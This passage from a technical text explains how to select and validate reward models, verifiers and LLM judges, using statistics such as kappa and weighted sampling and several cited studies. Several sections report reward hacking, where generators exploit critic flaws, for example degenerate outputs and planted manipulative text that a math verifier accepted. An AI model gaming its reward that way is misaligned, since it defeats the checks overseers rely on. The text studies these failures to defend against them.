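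Accuracy on the human pairs was the best single predictor of those votes, and the benchmark's correlation with them reached 0.77. A critic's accuracy in ranking the 20 chatbots overall barely predicted the votes. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, a summary of the same work, suggests that training depends on ranking individual responses, while ranking whole models matters for evaluation. Scoring each critic by its weakest prompt categories raised the correlation to 0.80. Frick and colleagues think this is because a generator in training can exploit a weakness in any one domain.

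A correlation across nine critics is imprecise. By the usual approximation, the 95% range around 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also compared many measures on the same nine critics, which tends to flatter whichever comes out on top. Some individual results are awkward too. Four of the nine critics produced generators that scored no higher than the untrained one. On the hard prompts, a baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which judges by length, was more accurate than three of the nine. One of those three still trained a generator that beat the untrained model by 22 points, while a critic three percentage points more accurate trained one that fell 2 points short of it. (On the usual Elo scale, 22 points means winning about 53% of votes.)

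The study's design also favoured accuracy as a predictor. Most training prompts came from the same pool as the benchmark's prompts, and the critics scored only the starting generator's outputs, so drift could not affect them. Frick and colleagues note that reinforcement learning, where the critic scores new outputs throughout training, may require different qualities in a critic. The result also depended heavily on the choice of labelled set. For the same nine critics, scores on RewardBench correlated negatively with the votes.

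Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2* to predict task performance better. Most of its questions pair one right response with three wrong ones, so guessing gets 25%. They tested 113 reward models on the benchmark and also had each pick the best of 16 responses from a single generator on tasks in mathematics, coding, factual recall and following instructions. Benchmark score and task performance had a correlation of 0.87. The correlation is that high partly because the models ranged from poor to excellent. Developers usually compare a few good models, as Frick and colleagues did when they found the negative correlation for the older RewardBench.

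Reinforcement learning with 17 of the critics gave different results. The benchmark identified the weak ones, but critics scoring anywhere from about 50 to 68 trained generators of similar quality. Critics did much worse when they were built from a different line of models than the generator, even with top benchmark scores. So did critics trained on different prompts from those used in the reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the top-scoring critic's training recipe to their own model instead of downloading that critic.

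### Critics with known amounts of label noise

Measuring exactly how much a generator loses to its critic's errors requires the true reward, which nobody has for human judgement. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, let a reward model stand in for the human. They trained ten reward models from one base model on the same preference data, flipping a different share of the labels for each. Each model took a turn as the truth, with the other nine as imperfect critics, which gives 90 pairings. For every critic they optimised a generator, once with best-of-n and once with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and computed

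$$\frac{J(\pi)-J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_0)}.$$

$J$ is the average true reward, $\pi_0$ is the starting generator, $\pi$ is the generator optimised against the critic, and $\pi^*$ is a generator optimised in the same way against the true reward. A value of 1 means the critic's errors did not reduce the gain in true reward, and a negative value means that optimising against the critic lowered the true reward.

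The rank correlation between a critic's accuracy and this ratio was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Wen and colleagues call the link weak, which seems to understate a correlation of 0.75. But critics with similar accuracy often led to quite different generators, and under PPO, choosing the most accurate critic worked about as well, on average, as always choosing the one of the nine that led to the second-best generator.

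The winner's-curse model from the previous section, in which the score is quality plus independent normal error, shows what accuracy would tell a developer if errors were pure noise. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between score and quality. When selection raises the score by some amount, the share of that gain that is real is $\rho^2$. For two random responses, the critic picks the better one with probability

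$$A=\tfrac12+\frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \rho^2=\sin^2\!\big(\pi(A-\tfrac12)\big),$$

where $\pi$ is the ordinary constant. At 65% accuracy, only 21% of the gain in score is real. At 75% it is half, as in the earlier example, and at 90% it is 90%. In this model accuracy determines everything, and stronger selection never lowers true quality.

The experimental results did not fit the model. When one reward model served as the ground truth, true reward hardly fell as best-of-n selection grew stronger. With another, it fell noticeably for nearly every critic, including critics about as accurate as those in the first case. The critics' errors must therefore have depended on the text in ways that accuracy doesn't measure.

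Testing on five responses per prompt instead of two raised the rank correlation slightly, from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. Expected calibration error was almost useless as a predictor. Under PPO, the most informative test pairs compared a response that the true reward ranked near the top with one it ranked near the middle, presumably because training pushes the generator towards highly ranked responses.

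One result weakens the case for testing critics on the generator's own text. When Wen and colleagues replaced RewardBench's mixture of responses with responses from the generator they were about to optimise, the correlation rose slightly for PPO, from 0.61 to 0.65, but fell for best-of-n, from 0.75 to 0.64. This may be because all ten reward models shared a base model and training texts and differed only in their label noise, so none was more familiar than another with any particular kind of text. Candidate critics in real use do differ in how familiar they are with particular kinds of text.

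### Critics that tie on the test set

A critic's random seed sets the starting values of its parameters and the order or sample of its training data. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, varied only the seeds. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, then trained five critics from each model for each task, giving 25 critics per task and size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing summaries consistent with their source. Within each group of 25, the critics had nearly identical accuracy on held-out data. For the largest size on the Reddit task, mean accuracy was 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

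When two critics from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 generated responses to the same prompt, they disagreed more than half the time on the Reddit and assistant tasks, at every size. Some of these disagreements must be between responses of nearly equal quality. But critics from other pretraining runs also scored a critic's chosen responses much lower than critics from its own run did, which is more worrying. Critics that share a pretraining run evidently share errors, and fine-tuning with a new seed doesn't remove them. The critics' rankings diverged further during reinforcement learning, especially when the penalty for moving away from the starting model was weak.

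This is called underspecification, because the training data and the test set together don't determine how the critic will behave on other text. A developer gets one of the 25 by luck, and held-out accuracy doesn't help in choosing among them.

Critics that tie on held-out accuracy sometimes differ in predictable ways. A generator trained by DPO can itself serve as a critic. By the formula in the earlier proof, its implied score for a response is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the factor by which training multiplied that response's probability, up to a constant for each prompt. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compared such implicit critics with ordinary reward models trained on the same preferences. On held-out data from the same source, the ordinary reward model was more accurate in 52% of runs, effectively a tie. On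 five other datasets, it was more accurate 95% of the time. The average difference was only about three percentage points, but training a small generator with each kind over two rounds gave a better generator with the ordinary reward model.

### Accurate critics that barely separate outputs

A critic can rank every pair correctly and still be a poor source of training reward. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, trace this to reward variance, the variance of the critic's score over the generator's own responses to a prompt:

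$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big].$$

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, and reward variance depends on how far apart they are.

To see why the distance matters, take the simplest possible generator, with one adjustable number $\theta_y$ for each response and probabilities $\pi(y)$ proportional to $e^{\theta_y}$. Write $\bar r$ for the average score. Leaving out the KL penalty, the gradient that training follows has components

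$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]}{\partial\theta_y}=\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big).$$

The squared gradient components add up to $\sum_y\pi(y)^2(r(y)-\bar r)^2$. Because $\pi(y)^2\le\pi(y)$, this sum is at most the reward variance, so the gradient's norm is at most the standard deviation of the scores. For example, if a generator has two equally likely responses, one good and one bad, a critic that scores them 0.9 and 0.1 gives gradient components of magnitude 0.2. A critic that scores them 0.51 and 0.49 is just as accurate, but its components have magnitude 0.005, which is forty times smaller.

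In this toy case, the developer could multiply the second critic's scores by 40. The problem is harder to spot when a critic's scores vary widely on text the generator never writes but only slightly on text it does write, because the overall range then looks adequate. For language models in general, Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount has a lower bound that scales as the variance to the power $-1/3$, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises that bound tenfold.

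The main experiment used a 2.8-billion-parameter generator and treated an existing reward model as the ground truth. Its five critics differed in how many of their training pairs came from the generator's own outputs and how many came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses from other models. The accuracies below are for pairs.

| Training pairs from the generator | Accuracy on UltraFeedback | Accuracy on the generator's outputs | Reward variance |
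|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 76.2% | 58.7% | 0.314 |
| 25% | 75.4% | 61.6% | 0.438 |
| 50% | 75.8% | 64.0% | 0.555 |
| 75% | 73.2% | 65.6% | 0.616 |
| 100% | 63.0% | 66.0% | 0.630 |

A developer choosing by accuracy on UltraFeedback would take the critic in the top row, which is the least accurate of the five on the generator's own outputs. Its accuracy is 17.5 percentage points lower there than on UltraFeedback. Some of the drop is probably due to harder pairs, because two responses from one generator tend to be closer in quality than two from different models. But the ranking of the critics also reverses, and harder pairs alone wouldn't explain that. Replacing half of the training pairs lowered accuracy by 0.4 points on UltraFeedback and raised it by 5.3 points on the generator's outputs.

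The researchers also built a critic with perfect accuracy and low variance by compressing the differences between the true scores without changing their order. Training with it raised the true reward more slowly than training with less accurate critics did. For the first couple of epochs (passes over the training prompts), training with an imperfect critic even raised the true reward faster than training with the true reward did. But with longer training, the gains from imperfect critics levelled off sooner and sometimes reversed. For best-of-n, only the order of the scores matters, so a perfectly accurate critic is always optimal.

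Variance alone is also not enough for choosing a critic. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the least accurate one had the highest variance for every generator tested. Its score rose the most in training, but the true reward did not rise with it. Which critic was best also depended on the generator, so no single leaderboard could have ranked the four correctly for every generator.

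### A verifier whose better test score hid a weakness

In mathematics, a critic often has a reference answer to compare with, which should make judging easy. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) studies such critics, called verifiers. It reports their precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, and their recall, the share of correct answers that are accepted. False accepts lower precision, and false rejects lower recall.

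The usual verifier is a set of hand-written rules for matching answers. When it accepts an answer, the answer is nearly always correct, but it rejects correct answers in unexpected formats, such as 45° where the reference is π/4. Almost all of its errors are therefore false rejects. On the hardest of four mathematics datasets, three common rule sets rejected 12% to 22% of the correct answers. Recall also fell as the generators became stronger.

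To recover correct answers that the rules had rejected, the researchers used a small language model to recheck every rejected answer. When the checker was a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with no training for this task, a generator trained by reinforcement learning averaged 57.3 on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0 when trained with the rules alone.

They then fine-tuned that small model to verify answers, using about 20,000 of its own judgements that matched GPT-4o's. In the static test, its average recall on the answers the rules had rejected rose from 0.49 to 0.62, and its precision rose from 0.68 to 0.73.

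At each checkpoint during training, GPT-4o served as the reference judge and graded the generator's answers to 1,000 training problems. Its grades had closely matched those of two human annotators on 1,000 examples (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.93). For about 450 iterations, the fine-tuned verifier's reward and the reference score moved together. Then the reward rose sharply, the reference score later fell steeply, and the generator's benchmark results collapsed. Even its best checkpoint averaged only 55.6. The reward and reference score did not diverge in this way with the untrained verifier or the rules.

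The generator had found degenerate outputs that the verifier accepted even though they contained no answer. The static test could not have revealed this, because its answers all came from a competent model trying to solve the problems. The training run also had no KL penalty to keep the generator close to that kind of text. The same thing happened on a second mathematics dataset near iteration 400, and on general science questions after about 200 iterations. At the end of the science run, the generator did slightly worse on a test of graduate-level questions than it had before training.

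The researchers next replaced real solutions to 471 problems with non-answers and manipulative text. The last column of the table below gives the range of acceptance rates across six kinds of replacement text.

| Model checking the rules' rejects | Precision | Recall | Planted text accepted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Untrained, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.68 | 0.49 | 5–26% |
| The same model, fine-tuned | 0.73 | 0.62 | 11–35% |
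| General-verifier, 1.5 billion | 0.90 | 0.86 | 4–29% |
| xVerify, 3 billion | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0–1% |

The first three verifiers are generative, meaning they write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. By contrast, xVerify is discriminative and outputs the verdict directly. When it supplied the second opinion in training, the gap between reward and reference score never exceeded 0.004 and did not grow. Huang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning gives misleading text more opportunity to influence the verdict, and they recommend discriminative verifiers. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of written reasoning, because xVerify is also twice the size, started from a different model and was trained on different data.

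The study does not show that static accuracy is worthless, since XVerify also beat the fine-tuned verifier by a wide margin on the ordinary test. But scores on that test did not reliably predict which verifiers would hold up in training. The generator exploited the verifier with the second-lowest scores but not the one with the lowest. Planted text was also an imperfect guide. It often fooled the untrained model, yet the generator never exploited that model in training, perhaps because the generator was too weak to find its flaws.

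### A procedure for choosing

Benchmark accuracy is good enough to discard poor candidates. To choose among the rest, the developer should draw a few hundred responses from the generator the critic will score, using the prompts planned for training, and have people label them. To find out only which of two critics is better, people need to label just the responses on which the critics' verdicts differ, since exactly one critic is right each time. Suppose two critics differ on 60 of 500 responses, and people agree with one of them 40 times. That critic is four percentage points more accurate on this generator's text, and a split that uneven would occur about once in 70 tries if the two were equally accurate. The developer can also use the same responses, without labels, to measure each critic's reward variance after putting the critics' scores on a common scale.

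A developer training a critic should train several with different seeds and compare their top choices from the same batches of responses. Frequent disagreement means the training data don't fully determine what the critic rewards. Varying the pretraining run reveals more than varying only the fine-tuning seed, though few developers can afford to repeat pretraining. Agreement is weaker evidence, because all the critics may have learned the same shortcut. In one experiment by Eisenstein and colleagues, lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the preference data. After reinforcement learning, lists made up about half of the outputs of models trained against three of five critics from different pretraining runs, and of a model trained against the five critics' average score.

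Two critics with equal accuracy can carry very different risks if one makes more false accepts and the other more false rejects, because training makes falsely accepted text more common and falsely rejected text rarer. The rules in the verifier study made almost no false accepts, and training with them never broke down. On the science questions, however, they rejected about half of the correct answers, and the resulting generator scored 3.6 points lower than one trained with general-verifier's help. When false accepts are the main concern, the developer should look first at the false accepts with the highest scores, and should also test whether the critic accepts text that no competent model would write, such as empty or irrelevant answers.

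The last check is a short trial training run with each finalist, during which people or a reference judge grade samples. Using the critic to pick the best of many responses takes less compute, but it tests the critic only on what the generator already writes, and the outputs that fooled the fine-tuned verifier became common only through training. The trial also has to be long enough to reveal a failure. The three runs that broke down did so after roughly 200, 400 and 450 iterations, so a 100-iteration trial would probably have missed the problem in all three.

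## Measuring agreement with humans on the generator's own outputs

A developer who has chosen a critic can estimate the second term of the gap (the critic's agreement with people on what the generator writes now) by having people label a sample of that text. Most of the recent examples below check a language model prompted to act as a judge rather than a trained critic, but the procedure is the same.

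### Taking a single measurement

The developer first settles everything that affects which texts go into the sample: the prompts, the generator version, the sampling settings, the maximum length and any selection by score, such as keeping the best of 16 outputs. The developer also sets the critic's threshold before seeing the labels, because changing it afterward would fit the critic to the data meant to test it.

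*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021), described in full below, reports that agreement between a toxicity classifier and people tended to be higher on longer samples. It also reports that cutting outputs off after 20 tokens sometimes left half a word at the end, which could trigger the classifier if the fragment happened to be a rude word.

A script with a fixed random seed should then draw the texts, so that nobody picks them by hand. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) drew 15 items from each of nine models this way, so that no single model with many borderline answers would dominate the check.

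Labellers should not see the critic's verdict, since people who know the critic rejected a text tend to look for a reason to reject it. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) hid both the verdict and the identity of the model under test. *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026), which checks a judge of meeting summaries, removed the judge's labels and shuffled the items within each meeting. Its labellers assessed one fact at a time, but the judge normally handled facts in batches, so the paper reran the judge on single facts. This makes the comparison fair, but the agreement figure describes the judge working on single facts, not the batched judging that produced the paper's main scores.

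The human labellers and the critic must also answer the same question. In the overeagerness study, one judge matched the human label on only 7 of 10 conversations, and the researchers attributed this to a labeller who applied a standard of importance that wasn't in the instructions. They may well be right, but an explanation found after the verdicts are known is weak, because people rarely check the agreements as carefully for human mistakes. It is safer to agree on how to read the instructions using a few practice texts, and leave those texts out of the count. The sample is also small, and 7 out of 10 is compatible with a true agreement anywhere from 35% to 93%. The researchers describe their check as a way to catch gross errors in the judge, which is about all that a sample of that size can do.

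Several people should label each text independently, and the developer should keep every individual label as well as the majority verdict, to measure how far people agree with one another. Finally, the developer should compare the critic's verdicts with the human ones in a table like the earlier one for the 1,000 held-out answers. The result holds for only one version of the generator, so the developer should measure again after further training.

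### Agreement beyond chance

Two labellers who both call nearly everything good will agree most of the time even if neither reads the texts. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, give it as

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement that chance would produce, usually calculated from how often each party uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

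In the earlier table, the critic accepted 62% of the answers and people judged 60% of them good. If the two sets of verdicts were unrelated, both would say "good" on $0.62\times0.60=37.2\%$ of the answers and both would say "bad" on $0.38\times0.40=15.2\%$. So $p_e=52.4\%$, and with observed agreement of 88%,

$$\kappa=\frac{0.88-0.524}{1-0.524}=0.75.$$

The critic gets about three quarters of the way from chance to perfect agreement. For a two-by-two table there is a shortcut, which *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* writes as

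$$\kappa=\frac{2(ad-bc)}{(a+c)(c+d)+(b+d)(a+b)},$$

with $a$ and $d$ the counts on which the two parties agree and $b$ and $c$ the counts on which they differ.

Kappa depends heavily on the base rate. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) compared a judge with a person on whether a chatbot playing a professional had admitted to being an AI in each of 200 responses. The person found 113 admissions and 87 non-admissions, and the judge agreed on 191 responses, giving 95.5% agreement and a kappa of 0.91. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026), three raters agreed 99.0% of the time on one question, yet their average kappa was only 0.17. About 99.3% of the labels fell in the same category, so chance alone would have produced about 98.6% agreement, and the raters could exceed that only slightly.

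The latter study therefore relies on Gwet's AC1, whose chance term shrinks as one label comes to dominate. AC1 seems reasonable for checking whether raters understood their instructions. It is a poor choice for a critic meant to find rare bad texts, because the low kappa usefully shows that nearly all of the agreement comes from the common kind of text.

### How human disagreement limits the result

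People disagree about text, as the labellers who compared summaries for Stiennon and colleagues did, and this limits any critic's measured agreement with them. Suppose every text has a label that most people would give it, and each labeller gives that label 80% of the time, independently of the others. A critic that always returns the label most people would give then agrees with a single labeller on 80% of texts, so it appears to be wrong on a fifth of them even though it makes no errors. It agrees with the majority of three labellers on 90% of texts, and with the majority of five on 94%.

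A critic can agree with human labellers more often than they agree with each other, although people often assume that agreement between labellers is the limit. In this example, two labellers agree on only $0.8^2+0.2^2=68\%$ of texts, while the perfect critic agrees with each of them on 80%. Richie and colleagues showed the effect in simulations where two annotators assigned labels at random, with probabilities that depended on a single feature of each item, and a simple model learned from their labels. The annotators' kappa with each other averaged 0.16. The model's kappa with the annotators averaged about 0.35, because it gave the likelier label every time while they sometimes gave the other one. Human agreement still predicted the model's agreement across simulations, with a correlation of 0.48. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) makes the related point that if the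 labels on a set are only 60% certain, any classifier's expected accuracy is about 60%, and the test can't be used to distinguish experts from novices.

A critic's agreement with humans is hard to interpret without knowing how often humans agree with each other. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a judge agreed with people on 86.7% of its verdicts (kappa 0.71), and people agreed with each other on 88.9% (kappa 0.76), so a better judge had little room to improve. The meeting-summary judge reached the human level on completeness but not on faithfulness or conciseness, a difference that a single overall score would have hidden.

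*A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) had four people score 168 generated images. The judge's kappa with each person was between 0.53 and 0.58, within the range for pairs of people, and its kappa with the majority was 0.73, higher than for any human pair. The second comparison favors the judge, because a majority label is less noisy than one person's labels and anyone would agree with it more. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) uses a fairer design, which leaves out one person at a time and compares how well the judge and that person agree with the remaining people. It warns that a judge can pass if the people are careless, and that someone could deliberately choose weak annotators to help a judge pass.

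Even when a critic passes this test fairly, the result is only limited evidence that it will be reliable in training. A tired labeller's mistakes are scattered across the texts, so a generator can't learn much from them. But a critic that makes the same number of mistakes may make them all on one type of text, and the previous sections described what happens when a generator finds that type.

Texts that people agree on are the most informative for testing a critic. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) collected five labels for each chatbot reply, and all five matched on only about a quarter of the replies. The judge agreed more with people when they agreed more with each other. On the unanimous replies, its agreement with people reached 0.93 for a two-way verdict but only 0.63 on a rating scale. A developer can report the critic's errors on unanimous texts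 separately, since human confusion is unlikely to explain them.

Annotators can disagree without mislabelling anything. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out that a preference between two responses usually has no single true answer. They also cite noise rates above 20% in many preference datasets, and note that tired or unqualified annotators may label almost at random. Comparing annotators with an expert doesn't separate reasonable disagreement from noise, so they propose monitoring whether each annotator is self-consistent instead. An annotator who gives opposite answers to the same pair on different days is adding noise, whatever their taste.

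### Sampling by the critic's verdict

When bad texts are rare, most of the labels in a random sample are wasted. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of a stream of 1,000 items that contains 20 clear defects. A random sample of 100 will contain about two of them, and if the critic misses one of the two, its estimated detection rate falls by 50 percentage points.

The remedy is to sort the outputs by the critic's verdict, sample each group separately, and then weight each group's result by its true size. If group $s$ contains $N_s$ of the $N$ outputs and the critic agrees with people on a share $\hat a_s$ of the texts labelled from that group, the estimated overall agreement is

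$$\hat A=\sum_s\frac{N_s}{N}\,\hat a_s .$$

Suppose a generator writes 10,000 outputs and the critic flags 200 of them as bad. People label all 200 flagged texts and a random sample of 200 from the other 9,800. They find 60 bad texts among the flagged ones and 2 in the random sample. Two in 200 is 1%, so the 9,800 unflagged texts should contain about 98 bad ones.

| | Humans judge bad | Humans judge good | Total |
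|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Critic flags | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Critic accepts (estimated) | 98 | 9,702 | 9,800 |
| Total | 158 | 9,842 | 10,000 |

The critic agrees with people on 9,762 of the 10,000 texts (97.6%), but only 60 of its 200 flags are correct (30%), and it catches only 60 of the 158 bad texts (38%). A critic that accepted everything would agree with people 98.4% of the time. Kappa is 0.32, which gives some indication of the problem, but Gwet's AC1 is about 0.98, which does not.

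In the unweighted sample of 400 texts, the critic agrees with people on 258 (64.5%) and flags 60 of the 62 they judged bad (97%). As estimates for the generator's full output, the first figure is far too low and the second far too high, because flagged texts make up half of the sample but only 2% of the output. The share of flagged texts that people judged bad is 30% with or without the weights, because it is calculated from flagged texts alone.

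The catch rate of 38% is also very uncertain, because it depends on just two bad texts found in a sample of 200 unflagged ones. That result is compatible with a true rate of bad texts among the unflagged ones from 0.12% to 3.6%, or between about 12 and 350 missed texts. The critic might be catching 83% of the bad texts or only 15%, while overall agreement would only change from 98.5% to 95.1%. Labelling more flagged texts can't reduce this uncertainty. The developer needs to label more unflagged texts, and one way to find the misses faster is to sample separately from those that scored just short of a flag. The overeagerness study included three borderline cases for each judge for a similar purpose, along with four positives and three negatives.

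In *Asking Back* (2026), a judge checked chatbot responses for a planted habit of style, a sentence of conditional advice. A majority of three raters agreed with the judge on 86% of 50 responses where it had found the habit and 92% of 50 where it had not, giving a kappa of 0.78. The judge found the habit in only 3.7% of the full set of responses, and reweighting to that rate lowered kappa to 0.40. *Asking Back* attributes the drop to how kappa behaves when one class is rare. But the same reweighting implies that the judge catches only about 29% of the responses that contain the habit. If 8% of its negatives are wrong, it misses the habit in 7.7% of all responses and correctly finds it in 3.2%. This estimate deserves more attention than the kappa, though it is shaky because it rests on four responses in a sample balanced across types of model.

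Reweighting also matters when comparing generators. The image study found that without it, the judge's apparent bias for one of the methods was off by more than 0.38 points. Some studies openly report figures without reweighting. The one on scientific laws, for example, presents its figures as the judges' reliability on the validation sample only.

A labelled sample can correct the critic's raw pass rate as well. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula from the literature on medical screening tests. In the notation of the base-rate example, with $t$ the share of good texts that the critic accepts and $f$ the share of bad ones, a critic that accepts a share $a$ of all texts implies a true share of good texts of

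$$g=\frac{a-f}{t-f}.$$

With $t=0.9$ and $f=0.3$, a pass rate of 60% means half the texts are good. At these values, the raw pass rate overstates the true share of good texts when that share is below 75% and understates it when the share is above 75%.

The values of $t$ and $f$ in the formula must hold for the generator's output, and unweighted counts from a sample drawn by verdict don't provide such values. The 400 labels above would give $t=198/338=0.586$ and $f=2/62=0.032$. With these values and $a=0.98$, the formula gives a share of good texts of 171%, while the reweighted table gives the correct 98.4%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that using error rates measured on one model's output to correct another model's score requires justification, and it recommends reporting both rates and a confidence interval for the corrected score.

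### The 2021 detoxification study

Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind used most of these methods in 2021. At the time, researchers usually made a language model less toxic by steering or filtering it with a classifier, then reported a lower score from a classifier. The DeepMind group wanted to know whether people would notice the improvement. Their generator had 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on C4, a large collection of web pages.

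The study used two toxicity classifiers. The researchers trained the first, a small language model called BERT, on public comments labelled for toxicity and used it as a filter. Its accuracy on its validation set was 96.8%. The generator wrote up to four continuations of a prompt, stopping at the first one the filter scored below 0.01 for toxicity. If none qualified, it returned the lowest-scoring one. For evaluation, the researchers used Perspective API, a commercial scorer trained on online comments. They trained a separate filter to avoid filtering and evaluating with the same scorer. The separation was incomplete, because another of their methods removed web pages from the generator's training data according to Perspective scores. The strictest version kept only 22% of the pages. A third method, PPLM, steered the generator's internal activations away from toxicity as it wrote.

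The methods worked well by the automatic measure. The generator wrote 25 continuations for each prompt, and the researchers counted how often at least one scored above 0.5 on Perspective. For non-toxic prompts, the rate was 44% for the original generator, 5% with the BERT filter and 1% with all three methods combined.

The human evaluation used 300 texts for each setting. High scores had become so rare that a random sample would have contained almost none, so the researchers sampled by score. They drew 35% of the sample from each of the two lower quarters of the scale and 15% from each of the two upper quarters, then weighted the ratings to correct for the uneven sampling. They kept texts scoring above 0.5 to 30% of the sample to limit the annotators' exposure to toxic material. At least three people from a pool of 49 rated each text, with texts from different settings mixed together.

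People found the treated models less toxic, and across the settings, average human ratings and average Perspective scores followed mostly the same order. But among texts that scored above 0.75, people judged far fewer to be toxic than expected from the scores, and the gap grew with stronger detoxification. For the strongly detoxified models, most of these high-scoring outputs were false rejects.

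Both findings can hold because of base rates. Suppose a scorer flags 80% of toxic texts and 0.5% of harmless ones. If 5% of a generator's outputs are toxic, 89% of the flags are right. If detoxification cuts the toxic share to 0.3%, the scorer flags far fewer texts, which correctly reflects the improvement, but only about a third of the remaining flags are right.

The false rejects had a pattern involving the word "gay", which appeared in 4.1% of the original generator's outputs that scored above 0.5, compared with 0.7% of all its outputs. For the model trained on the most strictly filtered data, the share among high-scoring outputs was 30.2%. Part of the rise must have occurred because other toxic text disappeared, so the scorer's characteristic mistakes made up a larger share of the high-scoring outputs. One of the researchers read 50 high-scoring continuations containing the word and judged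 32% to be false rejects, 34% toxic and 34% unclear.

A smaller comparison had a similar result. The researchers prompted the strictly filtered model with tweets in African-American English and in a dialect associated with white Americans. The model produced text that Perspective scored as toxic for 22% of the first group of prompts and 14% of the second. The average human ratings were 0.02 and 0.04, with standard errors of 0.03 and 0.04, so people found no sign of the disparity.

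The 96.8% accuracy is the BERT filter's on human comments, while the false rejects are Perspective's, so these results don't show that a classifier with 96.8% accuracy was mostly wrong on generated text. The study also reports the rank correlation between each classifier's score and the human ratings. From the original generator's outputs to those of the strictly filtered model with the BERT filter added, the correlation fell from 0.59 to 0.43 for BERT and from 0.49 to 0.17 for Perspective. Adding PPLM as well brought it back to 0.60 for BERT and 0.49 for Perspective, so agreement did not decline with every added method.

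The evidence on the highest scores is thin in places. With all three methods combined, only three texts scored 0.75 or more. The raters also disagreed a good deal (Krippendorff's alpha, a kappa-like measure for many raters, was 0.48), and the instructions left open how to treat sarcasm, quoted insults and neutral reports of violence. These problems make any single false reject debatable, but they don't easily explain why false rejects became more common as detoxification grew stronger, since the instructions were the same throughout. Welbl and colleagues doubted that lowering the automatic scores further would make people find the text less toxic.

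### A check with 96% agreement

Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* and were satisfied with their classifier. Knowledge editing changes selected parameters of a model to alter a particular behaviour, here compliance with harmful requests. The classifier was Gemini 2.0 Flash, a general language model asked to judge whether each response was safe. Two people independently labelled Qwen2-7B's responses to 100 attacks and settled their disagreements by discussion. Across the tests in English and Chinese, the classifier agreed with their labels at least 95% of the time.

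The results below are for English attacks and an editing method called DINM. The counts of shared verdicts, the share of correct flags and the kappas are calculated from the published figures.

| | Before editing | After editing |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unsafe according to people | 88 | 3 |
| Unsafe according to the classifier | 84 | 7 |
| Unsafe according to both | 84 | 3 |
| Agreement | 96% | 96% |
| Share of the classifier's flags that were right | 100% | 43% |
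| Cohen's kappa | 0.83 | 0.58 |

Agreement of 96% on 100 responses means the classifier and people disagreed on four. After editing, the classifier flagged seven responses as unsafe and people flagged three. Because these counts also differ by four, all four disagreements must be safe responses that the classifier flagged. Four of its seven flags were therefore wrong, but overall agreement was still high because 93 of the responses it judged correctly were safe and easy to recognise as safe. A classifier that called every response safe would have agreed with people slightly more often, at 97%.

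Before editing there were also four disagreements, but all were false accepts. The classifier therefore understated the edit's effect, measuring a fall of 77 unsafe responses where people counted a fall of 85. That error is tolerable for Dong and colleagues, who wanted to see whether editing works. But if a developer used the flags raised after editing to decide which responses to discard or punish, more than half of those decisions would be wrong, as they were for the high-scoring outputs in the 2021 study. With only seven flags, though, the true share could be very different.

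Dong and colleagues chose Qwen2-7B for the human check because its text deteriorated least under editing. By contrast, when they edited Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Ministral-8B with DINM at one fairly strong setting, the outputs were almost all repetition, such as a single word over and over, and the classifier labeled them safe. The researchers therefore added a repetition detector and counted an output as a failure if it was unsafe or repetitive. More human safety labels would not have exposed the problem, because a page of one repeated word is safe.

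## Following the gap as the generator changes

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues tested how reliable a critic remains as generators are optimized more strongly against it. They trained a series of generators against one reward model, an earlier version of their final one, and varied the strength of the KL penalty. Labellers then compared each generator's summaries of Reddit posts with the human-written ones.

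Light optimization against the reward model improved the summaries. With more optimization, human preference fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference. One heavily optimized generator had a KL divergence of 250 from its starting model, compared with 14 for the final 6.7-billion-parameter generator. The heavily optimized generator's summaries were long and full of oddities, though they still gave the rough gist of the post.

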